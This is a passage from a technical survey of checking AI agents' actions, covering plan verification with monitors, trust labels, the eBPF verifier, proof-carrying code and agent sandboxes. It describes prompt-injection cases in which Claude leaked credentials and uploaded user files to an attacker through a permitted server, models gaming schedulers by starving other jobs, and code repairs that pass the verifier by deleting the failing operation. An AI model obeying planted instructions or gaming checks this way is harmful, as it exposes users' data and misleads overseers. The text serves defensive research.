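The model writes a plan as a set of states connected by steps. Each step performs at most one action, and a condition called a guard can determine whether the plan may take it. The automated verifier Dafny then checks three things. Let Σ(s) be everything known about the plan's variables in state s, and g the guard on a step:

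1. Every tool call satisfies its precondition P, which means that Σ(s) ∧ g implies P.
2. The plan can't get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and in any state with guards g₁ to gₙ, Σ(s) must imply that at least one of them is true.
3. Every path through the plan follows the policy rules. For this, Dafny keeps a record of the calls on each path and of where each value came from.

In the paper's main example, a plan looks up an airline reservation, confirms that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already taken any of the flights. The plan cancels without this check, so Dafny rejects it. The model then gets the error message and can try again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

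If no version passes every check, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified plan. By default the plan is only a guide, so the model that carries it out can depart from it. A monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the rules, using the actual calls and results so far, and blocks any call that would break a rule. An optional strict mode permits only the steps of a fully verified plan.

A verified plan is useful even with a monitor, because a monitor can block a bad action but can't make the model take a required one. For example, one rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A verified plan includes that step on every path, and SOTERIA checks at the end of the task for any required steps still missing.

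He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four models. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of them, were:

| Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without breaking a rule, no guardrail | Same measure, best rival guardrail | Same measure, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service (50) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service (114) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
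| Files, terminal and documents (43) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

SOTERIA had no rule violations with any model. The evaluation counted violations of the same rules the monitor enforced, so this result shows that the monitor worked but not that the rules were right. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

The results in the third row, which is the closest to operating-system work, are less encouraging. With SOTERIA, Opus completed more of these tasks within the rules, but fewer overall than it did with no guardrail (18.6% against 30.2%). Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer overall with SOTERIA, while GPT-5.4-mini completed the same number and Gemini 3 Flash slightly more.

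Most of the improvement in rule-following came from the monitor. Compared with unverified plans, verification and reusable sub-plans reduced rule violations on the airline tasks from 13 to 12 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 22 for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero for both models. It also raised the share of tasks completed within the rules from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini, perhaps because a blocked model could return to the plan.

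These figures come from single runs. In a check with five runs of GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks and only three planning retries, SOTERIA completed an average of 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec, a rival monitor, completed 48.0%. The confidence intervals overlapped, so neither had a clear advantage in completing tasks, but only SOTERIA avoided every violation.

### Expressive languages and decidable checks

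No checker can decide exactly whether an arbitrary program will leak a secret, for the same reason that none can decide whether an arbitrary Bash script will ever delete `foo.txt`. TACIT, SPA and SOTERIA each answer an easier question, and the choice of question affects what an agent can write:

| | TACIT | SPA | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | Any loop or recursion, with no guarantee that it finishes | Only over the items of a collection | No cycles in a plan, but one action can process a list |
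| Conditions | Any | Simple comparisons | Expressions over the plan's variables |
| Data found at run time | The model can read ordinary results and write another program | Only the planned steps can use it | Guards choose a branch, and the model can depart from the plan |
| What must be trusted | Compiler, library, runtime and any local model that reads secrets | Checker, interpreter, labels and tool policies | Rules, descriptions of tools, Dafny and the monitor |

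TACIT can accept a full programming language because it checks which capabilities each function might use instead of tracing the data itself. The TACIT paper notes that precise tracing can take exponential time when functions receive other functions. With capture sets, the compiler can check each function separately, and checking a whole snippet usually takes under a second.

SOTERIA's checks are more detailed because its rules can depend on actual values, such as whether 24 hours have passed. That is one reason its plans can't contain cycles. Even without cycles, Dafny sometimes fails to finish a proof within the time limit, and the monitor then has to enforce the rule.

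### What is lost when the plan comes first

A plan written before the agent reads any data has to cover whatever the agent might find. That is easy for "delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`", but not for "find out why this test fails and fix it", where each error message determines which file to open next. A plan can include branches for expected outcomes, but SPA can't add a step partway through a request. If a tool fails, SPA stops without revising the plan, so a loop that fails on the sixth of ten deletions leaves five files deleted.

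Trust labels can also block legitimate requests, because data is often supposed to influence what the agent does. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the files named in `list.txt`. An SPA plan can read the list, extract the names and loop over them. But if someone else could have written the list, its contents are untrusted, and a deletion tool that requires trusted input can't use them, because the labels don't distinguish the user's request from an attack.

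Girrens and Wang measured how label checks affect SPA on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections. Without label checks, SPA using GPT-5.4-nano completed 53.0% of tasks when there was no attack, and four of 949 attacks succeeded. With label checks, no attack succeeded, but SPA completed 29.0% of tasks.

The labels stopped only four attacks and almost halved the number of completed tasks. The test probably understates their value, though, because most of the attacks planted instructions, which a fixed plan already ignores. Labels matter more when an attacker plants a false value, such as a bank account number that a legitimate plan will use. The experiment also didn't compare the system with an agent that could replan, so it doesn't show how much fixing the plan in advance reduced task completion.

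In another test, on tasks spread over several requests, the model could see results saved from earlier requests while it was planning, without label checks. This raised the completion rate from 62.5% to 65.9% and the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. The test is weak evidence about security, because the attacks weren't designed to exploit saved results.

An agent using TACIT avoids much of this loss because it can read ordinary output before writing its next program. But that output can contain a prompt injection, which could influence the next program in a way it couldn't influence a fixed plan.

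## How is model-written code checked before it enters the kernel?

TACIT, SPA and SOTERIA check programs that run outside the kernel, where the operating system can still block a bad system call. Code inside the kernel has no such protection, and one bad memory access can crash the whole machine. Linux nevertheless accepts new kernel code through eBPF, which has been part of Linux since December 2014, so people have far more experience with it than with any of the action languages for agents.

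### From source code to a running program

Suppose an agent writes a program that drops every incoming UDP packet, a common kind of network message. Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, follow a program like this through Linux 6.7, released in January 2024:

1. A compiler turns the source code, usually C or Rust, into eBPF bytecode. These are instructions for a simple abstract machine with 11 registers, which each hold one number or address, and a small stack for temporary data.
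2. A loader hands the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf` system call.
3. The eBPF verifier examines the program's control flow and then simulates every path through it. If it can't establish that the program is safe, the kernel refuses to load it.
4. The kernel optimises an accepted program, compiles it into the processor's own instructions and returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the loaded program.
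5. A second `bpf` call attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel where some event triggers it. Here the event is the arrival of a packet at a particular network device.

The program then runs on every packet until the loader closes the attachment.

eBPF has most of the parts of a formal action language. The instruction set provides the grammar, and the eBPF verifier works out a type for each register. A program's category, such as packet filter or tracing program, determines which helper functions in the kernel it may call. Because the check applies to the bytecode, it works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the source. The compiler in step 1 also stays outside the trusted computing base, although the kernel's own compiler in step 4 is inside it.

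### Following every path

The eBPF verifier checks control flow by treating the program as a graph, with arrows from each instruction to those that can come next. It follows the arrows from the first instruction and rejects the program if it can't reach every instruction, if one function can run on into the next, or if it can't determine that a loop will end.

The second check simulates the instructions without knowing the actual input. At the start, only register r1 has a value, a pointer to an object that describes the event, such as the packet. For each register, the eBPF verifier records whether it holds a number or a pointer. It also records the range of possible values for a number, or the kind of object and the position within it for a pointer. In an example from the kernel documentation's page *eBPF verifier*, copying r1 into r2 makes r2 a pointer too, but adding r1 to itself produces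 a plain number, which the program can't use as an address.

When a branch could go either way, the eBPF verifier splits its state in two and explores both sides. For example, after `if (size < 0) return 0;`, the verifier records that `size` is at least 0 on the path that continues. Each branch can double the number of paths, so the verifier saves its state at certain points. If another path reaches the same point in an equivalent state, the verifier doesn't explore the rest again.

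No checker can decide for every program whether it finishes, so the eBPF verifier limits the total number of instructions it will explore. If it hits that limit before it has checked every path, it rejects the program, even if the program would have finished.

### What the eBPF verifier establishes

According to Gbadamosi and colleagues, the eBPF verifier aims to accept only programs that finish, access only memory they may use, treat each piece of data as the right type, and release any memory and locks they take. It also aims to reject programs that pass kernel addresses to ordinary programs or hold two locks at once. The limit of one lock prevents two programs from blocking each other forever, each waiting for a lock the other holds.

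These properties are the same for every program, whatever its purpose. If a user asks an agent for a program that logs file deletions and the agent attaches it to file creation instead, the program can satisfy all these properties and still log the wrong events.

The eBPF verifier doesn't always achieve even these aims. In *BeePL*, Priya, Besson and colleagues (2025) collect known flaws that let unsafe programs through. One flaw, from 2021, let a program test that a 64-bit number wasn't zero and then divide by its lower 32 bits, which could still be zero. Their remedy is BeePL, a typed language whose compiler adds the missing test.

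*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes eBPF's safety model as non-adversarial. The model is meant to stop programming errors from crashing or hanging the kernel, and it depends on a trusted user with administrator rights loading the program. An agent that has followed a prompt injection doesn't fit that assumption. A runtime that lets an agent load eBPF programs directly therefore gives the agent powerful rights and relies on a check not designed to stop a hostile author.

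### A safe program that the kernel rejects

The eBPF verifier also rejects programs that are safe. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, work through one that stores two stack traces, which are lists of the functions a program was in the middle of running. It writes them one after the other into an 800-byte buffer:

```
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buffer, 800, ...);
if (usize < 0) return 0;
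ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, buffer + usize, 800 - usize, ...);
```

The helper `bpf_get_stack` writes a stack trace at the address in its second argument, using at most the number of bytes in its third. It returns the number of bytes it wrote, or a negative number if it failed. If the first trace takes 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300 and can take at most 500 bytes, so it can't go past byte 800. The same limit holds for any other first trace size, `usize`, because the second trace starts at byte `usize` and can take at most 800 − `usize` bytes.

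The eBPF verifier misses this because it keeps a separate range for each value. After the second line, it has established that `usize` lies between 0 and 800. The second write therefore starts somewhere in [0, 800], and its maximum length is also somewhere in [0, 800]. To find where the write could end, the eBPF verifier adds the two ranges:

[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]

The verifier rejects the program because 1600 is past the end of the buffer. The program could only reach 1600 if `usize` were 800 when it calculates the start and 0 when it calculates the length. Separate ranges for the start and length can't rule that out, because they don't record that both are calculated from `usize`.

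Some analysis methods track such relations, but Cai and colleagues consider them too slow and complex to put in the kernel. Developers usually rewrite the program instead. Jia and colleagues found 72 changes in three large eBPF projects that people had made only because the verifier rejected safe code. The most common workaround was to split or simplify a program that exceeded the complexity limits. BMC, a cache for web data, needed seven eBPF programs for a design that called for two.

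Jia and colleagues propose dropping the eBPF verifier for such programs. In their system, Rex, developers write in the safe part of Rust, the compiler checks memory use, and a small runtime stops programs that run too long or use too much stack. The drawback is that the Rust compiler and its tools become part of the trusted computing base.

### Proofs that travel with the program

Another solution is to keep the eBPF verifier and give it a proof when its own analysis fails. Let s be `usize`, o the position where the second write starts, and t = o + (800 − s) the furthest point it can reach. The kernel needs to know that t is at most 800. It can ask whether there is a counterexample, as a checker does for an agent's action:

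(0 ≤ s ≤ 800) ∧ (t > 800)

An SMT solver outside the kernel finds that this is unsatisfiable and writes out the reasoning as a certificate. For this program, the certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The write starts at o = s. This takes 20 steps, which remove conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.
2. Replacing o with s gives t = s + (800 − s) = 800.
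3. The formula requires t > 800, which now means 800 > 800. That is a contradiction, so no counterexample exists.

The kernel checks each step of the solver's certificate and can then accept the write. It doesn't have to trust the solver, because a certificate for a wrong answer would contain an invalid step.

This is a form of proof-carrying code. George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to kernel extensions in 1996, using packet filters as their example. In their design, the kernel's owner had to trust the proof checker and the rules of logic it used. Around 2000, Andrew Appel and Amy Felty began work on a version that removed the need to trust these by proving the rules from more basic principles.

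According to Cai and colleagues, a later project, ExoBPF, tried proof-carrying code for eBPF, but the proofs became very large and the project ended. Two more recent systems keep proofs small by requesting one only where the eBPF verifier cannot establish safety on its own. The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) pauses the verifier while a solver searches for a proof. In Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler prepares the proofs in advance and stores them with the program. Together, the two systems have enabled the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it had rejected.

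### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

BCF's proof checker is about 5,000 lines of C that run inside the kernel. If it accepts an invalid proof, the kernel may load an unsafe program. When Cai and colleagues set out to describe the checker mathematically, they found 13 bugs:

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts certain proof steps without checking them | 1 |
| A rule of reasoning is wrong | 6 |
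| The checker doesn't test whether a rule applies, or whether a value exists | 4 |
| The checker itself makes a memory error | 2 |

Several of the wrong rules hold for ordinary whole numbers but fail for computer integers, which wrap around when they get too large. Cai and colleagues discovered one of these when they tried and failed to prove it correct in Lean.

In certificates for 361 real program files, 7.2% of the steps were of a kind that the checker accepted without verifying them. The proof about the 800-byte buffer contains one such step. The unchecked steps in these certificates may well be correct, but the checker provided no evidence that they were. Cai and colleagues also confirmed that forged proofs could pass BCF's checker in a running kernel.

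### What Keel proves

Keel is a replacement for BCF's checker, with proofs about its behaviour that hold for every possible certificate, including malformed and malicious ones.

The most important result is that Keel is sound, meaning that if it accepts a certificate for a formula φ, φ is unsatisfiable. The proof is by induction over the steps. Keel starts with no conclusions, and each of its 50 rules adds only conclusions that are true whenever φ is true. So if the last conclusion is "false", which is never true, φ can never be true either.

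That argument is about a version of the checker written in Lean, which can't run in the kernel. Cai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version, about 6,600 lines in a small subset of C, and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does. They also proved that it never misuses memory and always releases what it has taken. A further proof shows that its time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input, so a small certificate can't tie up the kernel. Keel enforces this by setting two budgets at the start and rejecting the certificate if either runs out. The proofs that connect the C code to the Lean version and limit the code's time and memory use take about 65,000 lines, roughly ten times as many as the code.

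In tests on a kernel with BCF's patches added, Keel and the old checker gave the same result on 1,588 program files, and Keel checked certificates 1.3 times faster in total. Keel rejected the forged proofs and accepted 16 valid certificates that the old checker had rejected.

The trusted computing base is smaller but still substantial. It includes a 268-line program that prints the C code, the C compiler, and the written descriptions of computer arithmetic, the C subset and the kernel functions that Keel calls. It also includes the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the formula. If the verifier left the end of the buffer out of the formula, Keel would correctly check a proof of the wrong formula.

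Keel is itself kernel code that models helped to write. Cai and colleagues chose the design and the theorems, and used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help develop the checker, the C code and the proofs. They don't have to trust the models' reasoning, because Lean checks every proof. The proofs give a much stronger guarantee than the eBPF verifier does, because they cover what the code is meant to do as well as how it uses memory. This was possible because "accept only valid proofs", unlike most requests to an agent, has an exact mathematical definition.

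### Getting a program accepted

Kgent (2024) was an early system that used an agent to turn requests in ordinary language into eBPF programs. When models write such programs, the kernel soon rejects some of them, and its error messages do little to help the models fix the code.

In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 eBPF verifier rejections from programming forum questions, bug reports and the kernel's own tests. The program had a bug in 191 cases, while in the other 44 the source code was correct and the compiler, the set-up or the verifier caused the rejection. Nearly half of all rejections returned the same general error code, and the most frequent message covered nine different causes.

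The main difficulty is that an error message identifies the instruction where the eBPF verifier stopped, but the mistake is often earlier. A program might check that a pointer is within bounds, then change it in a way that makes the verifier treat it as a plain number. The error appears only when the program uses the pointer. A tool called bpfix searches the verifier's log for the point where the verifier stopped treating the value as a pointer, and reports that line along with what the program needs to re-establish.

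The researchers then gave three models 75 faulty programs to repair, with either the raw log or the report from bpfix. A repair had to load and pass two further tests, one of whether the program worked and one of whether it kept the meaning of the source. The results for a single attempt were:

| Model | Information | Repairs that loaded | Repairs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | Raw log | 64 | 28 |
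| GLM 5.2 | bpfix | 69 | 38 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Raw log | 53 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | bpfix | 64 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Raw log | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | bpfix | 22 | 8 |

The report from bpfix helped every model, but even with it, 31 of the 69 programs from GLM 5.2 that the kernel accepted failed a later test. A model can satisfy the eBPF verifier by removing or changing the operation that caused the error, but the program may no longer do its job. An agent that stops once a program loads would have reported all 69 as repaired.

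With bpfix, a second attempt after feedback raised the number of programs GLM 5.2 repaired from 38 to 52. The models tested are open models well behind the best ones of late 2026, which would probably repair more.

### Accepted programs that are still wrong

People also write eBPF programs that load without trouble and then misbehave. Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *HEIMDALL*, found nine bugs in widely used programs that the eBPF verifier had accepted. They include the following:

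| Program | What went wrong | Why the eBPF verifier accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that records commands typed in Bash | It filled only part of an 84-byte record and sent all of it, including leftover kernel data | Linux waives its rule against reading unset memory for privileged tracing programs |
| A monitor of file activity | It copied 4,096 bytes for every filename, however short the name was | The copy fitted into its destination |
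| A monitor of disk activity | It cut the names of commands to 8 bytes when there was room for 16 | A shorter write is still within bounds |
| BMC, the cache for web data | It returned the number 2 to let a packet through, at a hook where 2 means "drop" | Any whole number is a valid result |
| Katran, Meta's system for spreading network traffic | It used `=` where it needed `==`, so it changed a value it meant to compare | The program may change that value |

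The eBPF verifier checks bytecode, which lacks much of the information in the source code. For example, "pass" and "drop" have become numbers, and a record's name field has become a stretch of bytes. A check on the source code can still use that information. Developers have fixed eight of the nine bugs that Dasu and colleagues reported. The remaining bug is in BMC, a project that has been inactive since 2021.

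Heimdall, the system that found them, uses a language model to translate eBPF programs from C to Rust, whose stricter types prevent many such mistakes. The translation has to compile, load, and follow a set of rules for safe Rust. Heimdall then works out formulas for what both versions do and asks the solver Z3 whether any input could make them behave differently. For every input x that meets a condition S, the requirement is:

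S(x) implies C(x) = R(x)

Here C(x) and R(x) are the results of the C and Rust versions. Each includes the return value, every message the program sends, and the final contents of its maps, the tables that eBPF programs share with ordinary processes. Condition S requires that every call to a helper function succeeds and that unset memory contains zeros. Without S, a translation that fixed the Bash tool's leaking record would fail the test because it would differ from the faulty original.

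If Z3 finds a difference, a language model judges whether the error is in the translation or the original. It sends a bad translation back for another attempt and reports a suspected bug in the original to the developer.

Using Claude Opus 4.6, Heimdall translated 109 of 115 programs and proved the translations equivalent in this sense. It partly proved three more, and the last three were too complex for the analysis. The result depends on Heimdall's own model of eBPF, including its descriptions of 56 helper functions. Dasu and colleagues tested that model by running ten pairs of programs 100 times each, and the outputs matched every time.

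They also compared Heimdall with coding agents that had no access to its checks, on 51 of the programs. In each cell, the first number is for the agent alone and the second is for the same agent with Heimdall:

| Model | Loaded | Proved equivalent | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 → 51 | 11 → 50 | 6 → 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 → 51 | 10 → 49 | 5 → 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 → 51 | 6 → 36 | 3 → 35 |
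| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 → 51 | 8 → 44 | 2 → 40 |

On its own, Opus wrote 49 programs that the kernel accepted, but only 11 that Heimdall could prove equivalent to the originals. Some of the failures were less serious than these counts suggest. Across all the experiments, about a quarter of the translations that failed on equivalence kept data in a different kind of storage from the original, and about 36% stored wrong values. The last column also includes Rust style rules that the agents working alone could not have known.

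Equivalence is a useful goal for a translation because the old program serves as the specification. Heimdall has no other description of what a program is meant to do, so if the old program contains a mistake that is valid in both languages, the translation can repeat it and still be proved equivalent. When an agent writes a new program from a request, there is no old version to compare it with.

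### Schedulers that starve other programs

Scheduling shows another limit of the eBPF verifier. A scheduler decides which program runs next on each processor core. Since version 6.12, Linux has let eBPF programs do this job through a framework called sched_ext.

Suppose a model writes a scheduler that picks the user's database whenever it has work to do, and a backup job otherwise. Each decision is quick and uses memory correctly, so the eBPF verifier can accept the program. But if the database always has work, the backup never runs, which is called starvation. The verifier checks that the scheduler finishes each time the kernel calls it, but starvation only appears over many calls.

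Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, built a system called SchedCP that puts new schedulers through three stages of checks:

1. The eBPF verifier checks memory safety and termination.
2. A separate analysis of the code looks for flaws specific to schedulers, such as starvation and unfair treatment of some programs.
3. The scheduler runs in a small virtual machine, where SchedCP tests its behaviour and speed.

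A scheduler that passes the checks gets a signed token for a trial on the real machine, and SchedCP removes the scheduler if performance drops. The agent never needs administrator rights. A separate program decides what to load, which addresses the mismatch with eBPF's safety model.

Without SchedCP, Claude Code succeeded in writing a simple scheduler in one of three attempts, which took 33 minutes and cost $6. With SchedCP, a new scheduler took about 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45. The best-known result, compiling the Linux kernel 1.79 times faster than with the default scheduler, came from choosing and configuring an existing scheduler. Newly written schedulers reduced the average delay for a set of batch jobs by 20%. The paper doesn't report how many faulty schedulers each stage caught, so it is hard to judge how well the analysis for starvation works.

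Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, handle starvation by measuring it. Their system, from November 2026, has a model write a scheduler for one important program that shares a machine with one background job. They warn that a model told only to speed up the important program may do so by starving everything else, which they describe as reward hacking. MorphSched therefore also sets a minimum for the background job. Let T₀ be the amount of work the job does per second under the default scheduler, T the amount under the new one, and ρ the share it must keep. The shortfall is:

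V = max(0, (ρT₀ − T) / T₀)

MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if V is zero and the important program meets its own target. In one test, the important program was the database Redis, and the background job completed 40,743 operations per second under the default scheduler. With ρ at 0.85, the background job would have to complete at least 34,632 operations per second. It kept 89.2% of its original speed under the new scheduler, which is above that minimum. The new scheduler also kept the delay for 99% of Redis requests within 10.9 milliseconds, down from 14.1.

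The final schedulers improved the main measure in all 120 combinations of machine, program and background job, by 26.5% on average. In a sample of 69 attempts, 12 failed to compile or to pass the eBPF verifier, 33 passed those checks but missed their performance targets, and MorphSched accepted the other 24. A capable model with good feedback therefore had less trouble getting the kernel to accept a scheduler than making the scheduler do what the task required.

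The acceptance test measures only the two named programs. The Redis scheduler had a shared queue meant to keep all other programs running, but V would stay at zero even if one of those programs stalled. If sched_ext detects a stalled program, it can remove the scheduler as a last resort. Zhang and colleagues recommend stronger code analysis and longer stress tests before anyone uses these schedulers in production, and they don't present their own tests as a proof of correctness.

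## How does the operating system enforce the limits at run time?

When a checker approves `python cleanup.py`, it approves only that line of text. The script can then start other programs, open files and contact other machines, and the checker does not check those actions.

Even a precise approval can be out of date by the time the action runs. Suppose a checker confirms that `build/foo.txt` is inside the project and lets an agent delete it. Before the deletion runs, another process replaces the directory `build` with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. The kernel follows the link, and the agent deletes the `foo.txt` there instead. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

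The kernel can close both gaps. Every program the script starts has to go through the kernel, which can apply a rule to the file it has found as part of the same operation. A check inside the agent's runtime is weaker, because the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested run such checks with the same privileges as the code that processes untrusted input.

### Limits set before the program starts

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents that run on a developer's own machine, next to private keys and unrelated projects. The sandbox needs no administrator rights and combines three Linux features.

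Landlock lets a process permanently give up some of its own access. Before an agent's command starts, Sandlock lists which directories the command may read, which it may change, and which network ports it may use. The kernel enforces these limits on the command and every process it starts, and none of them can remove the limits. If `cleanup.py` tries to open a private key outside the permitted directories, the call fails, however the script writes the path.

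A seccomp filter, which can block a type of call but can't read filenames, covers system calls for which Landlock has no rules.

These limits are coarser than the rules of a formal action language. Landlock grants the right to delete files for a whole directory. If a checker has approved the deletion of only `foo.txt`, Landlock can confine deletions to the project directory, but it can't stop the program from also deleting `notes.txt` in the same directory.

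### Decisions that depend on run-time values

Some rules need information that exists only while the program is running. The third feature, seccomp user notification, handles these. When the program makes certain system calls, the kernel pauses it and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. Sandlock divides the work as follows:

| Rule | When Sandlock decides | What enforces it |
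|---|---|---|
| Which directories the program may read or change | Before the program starts | Landlock |
| Which TCP ports it may connect to | Before the program starts | Landlock |
| Which system calls it may never make | Before the program starts | seccomp filter |
| Which machine it may contact | At each connection | Supervisor |
| Which kinds of web request it may send | At each request | A local proxy |
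| Whether to tighten the rules when a new program starts | At that moment | Supervisor, which asks the agent's runtime |

The supervisor could easily introduce a race of its own. Suppose it reads the address a program wants to contact, approves it and tells the kernel to continue. The kernel then reads the address again from the program's memory, where another thread may have changed it. Sandlock avoids this by never letting the original call continue:

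1. The program asks to connect, and the kernel pauses it.
2. The supervisor copies the address once and compares the copy with the list of permitted destinations.
3. If the address is on the list, the supervisor obtains a duplicate of the program's socket, its end of the network connection.
4. The supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address.
5. The program receives the result and carries on.

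Starting a new program is harder, because the supervisor can't do it on the original program's behalf. The kernel has to read the arguments again after the supervisor does. Sandlock therefore freezes every thread and process that could change the arguments in memory before it reads them. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call.

Sandlock avoids the problem for file paths by leaving the decision to Landlock. The runtime can add path restrictions while a program runs, but it never approves an access by reading the path's text.

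These run-time decisions are useful when a task moves from one phase to another. Installing a package needs the network, but running its tests usually doesn't. The runtime can detect when the test program starts and then withdraw network access. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name for protection, because hostile code can rename `curl` or contain its own version of it. The runtime can still use the name as a clue about when to withdraw network access, because the withdrawal works against any program, whatever its name.

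Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different limits. For example, one stage can read private files but has no network access, and it passes its output to a second stage that can't open those files. The kernel enforces this separation, but Sandlock doesn't check what passes between the stages. If the second stage has network access and the first sends it a key, the key can still leave the machine. Preventing this requires the kind of information-flow control that TACIT and SPA provide.

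### Reversible file changes and the cost of isolation

Like Tether, Sandlock can hold a program's file changes in a separate layer. When the program finishes, the user or the runtime can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. If an agent deleted `*.txt`, `notes.txt` would appear in the list of changes before the real file was deleted. The layer doesn't cover network requests. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back web requests until someone accepts the result, but they leave this to future work.

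On a laptop-class processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the running time of a trivial command. Docker, the best-known container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second with Sandlock and 75,500 without it, while Docker reached about 76% of the normal speed. Passing messages through the supervisor raised the round-trip time between two local programs from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time a language model call takes.

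Sandlock also passed all ten of its functional checks, including one that tested whether it refuses to read a file outside the permitted directories. These checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but they don't measure how well Sandlock resists a determined attacker.

Other isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel handles the program's system calls. The startup times here are Wang and Zheng's approximate figures, and their own measurements cover only Sandlock and Docker:

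| Method | Kernel that handles the program's calls | Startup time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | The machine's own | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap or Firejail | The machine's own | 30 ms |
| Docker container, without administrator rights | The machine's own | 300 ms |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | 200 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | A separate kernel inside a small virtual machine | 100 ms |

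A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a separate view of the machine. Containers, Sandlock and bubblewrap all share the machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. With gVisor, the program calls its substitute kernel and reaches much less of the real one. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside a microVM normally still has to break out through the software that runs the virtual machine.

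Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM when mutually hostile users share a machine. For one developer running dozens of short commands a minute, a faster sandbox may be better. A virtual machine also can't protect files the user shares with it.

### How current coding agents confine commands

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, both use sandboxes that the operating system enforces. According to Anthropic's documentation, checking a command's text isn't enough because an approved command may do more than its name suggests, but the sandbox still limits what it can do. OpenAI's *Sandbox* states that programs such as `git` and test runners inherit the limits when Codex starts them.

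| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working directory, a temporary directory and any the user adds | The workspace |
| What commands can read | Nearly everything, including files with passwords and keys | Nearly everything |
| Network access | Through a proxy that checks each destination | Off unless the user allows it |
| On macOS | Seatbelt, which is part of the system | Seatbelt |
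| On Linux | bubblewrap | bubblewrap |
| On Windows | No sandbox, except inside the Linux subsystem WSL2 | Separate user accounts and firewall rules |

These designs change quickly. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) found that Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux, but OpenAI now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap.

The first prototype of Codex's Windows sandbox discouraged network access but didn't prevent it. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the prototype set environment variables that sent network traffic to a dead address. That stopped many ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account.

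Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and local tool servers run with the user's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside. The user, a second model or an existing rule may approve the retry, depending on the settings, and in the most permissive mode it runs without approval. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Sandlock will not run on a kernel that lacks the features it needs, and administrators can make Claude Code equally strict.

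Anthropic uses stronger isolation in other products. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company's chat service runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers, while Cowork, a desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine. Cowork is meant for office work, and people without programming experience can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends virtual machines or other isolated computers for agent workloads.

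In an internal test at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked routine but included an instruction to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so there was little to mark it as an attack. A sandbox that hid the credentials and blocked the destination would have prevented the leak.

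Cowork's sandbox failed to stop a data leak. Its network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the rules restricted only destinations, so any request to a permitted server was allowed. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

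### Rules that depend on earlier actions

The sandboxes above mainly restrict which resources a program can reach. They can't express a rule such as "don't commit code unless the tests have passed", because saving a commit is fine at one moment and forbidden at another. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, present an engine that enforces such rules inside the kernel. They developed it after studying the instruction files that projects write for coding agents. For a JavaScript project, the rule could look like this:

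```
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule tests-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
  since write "**/*.js"
  because "Run npm test, then commit."
```

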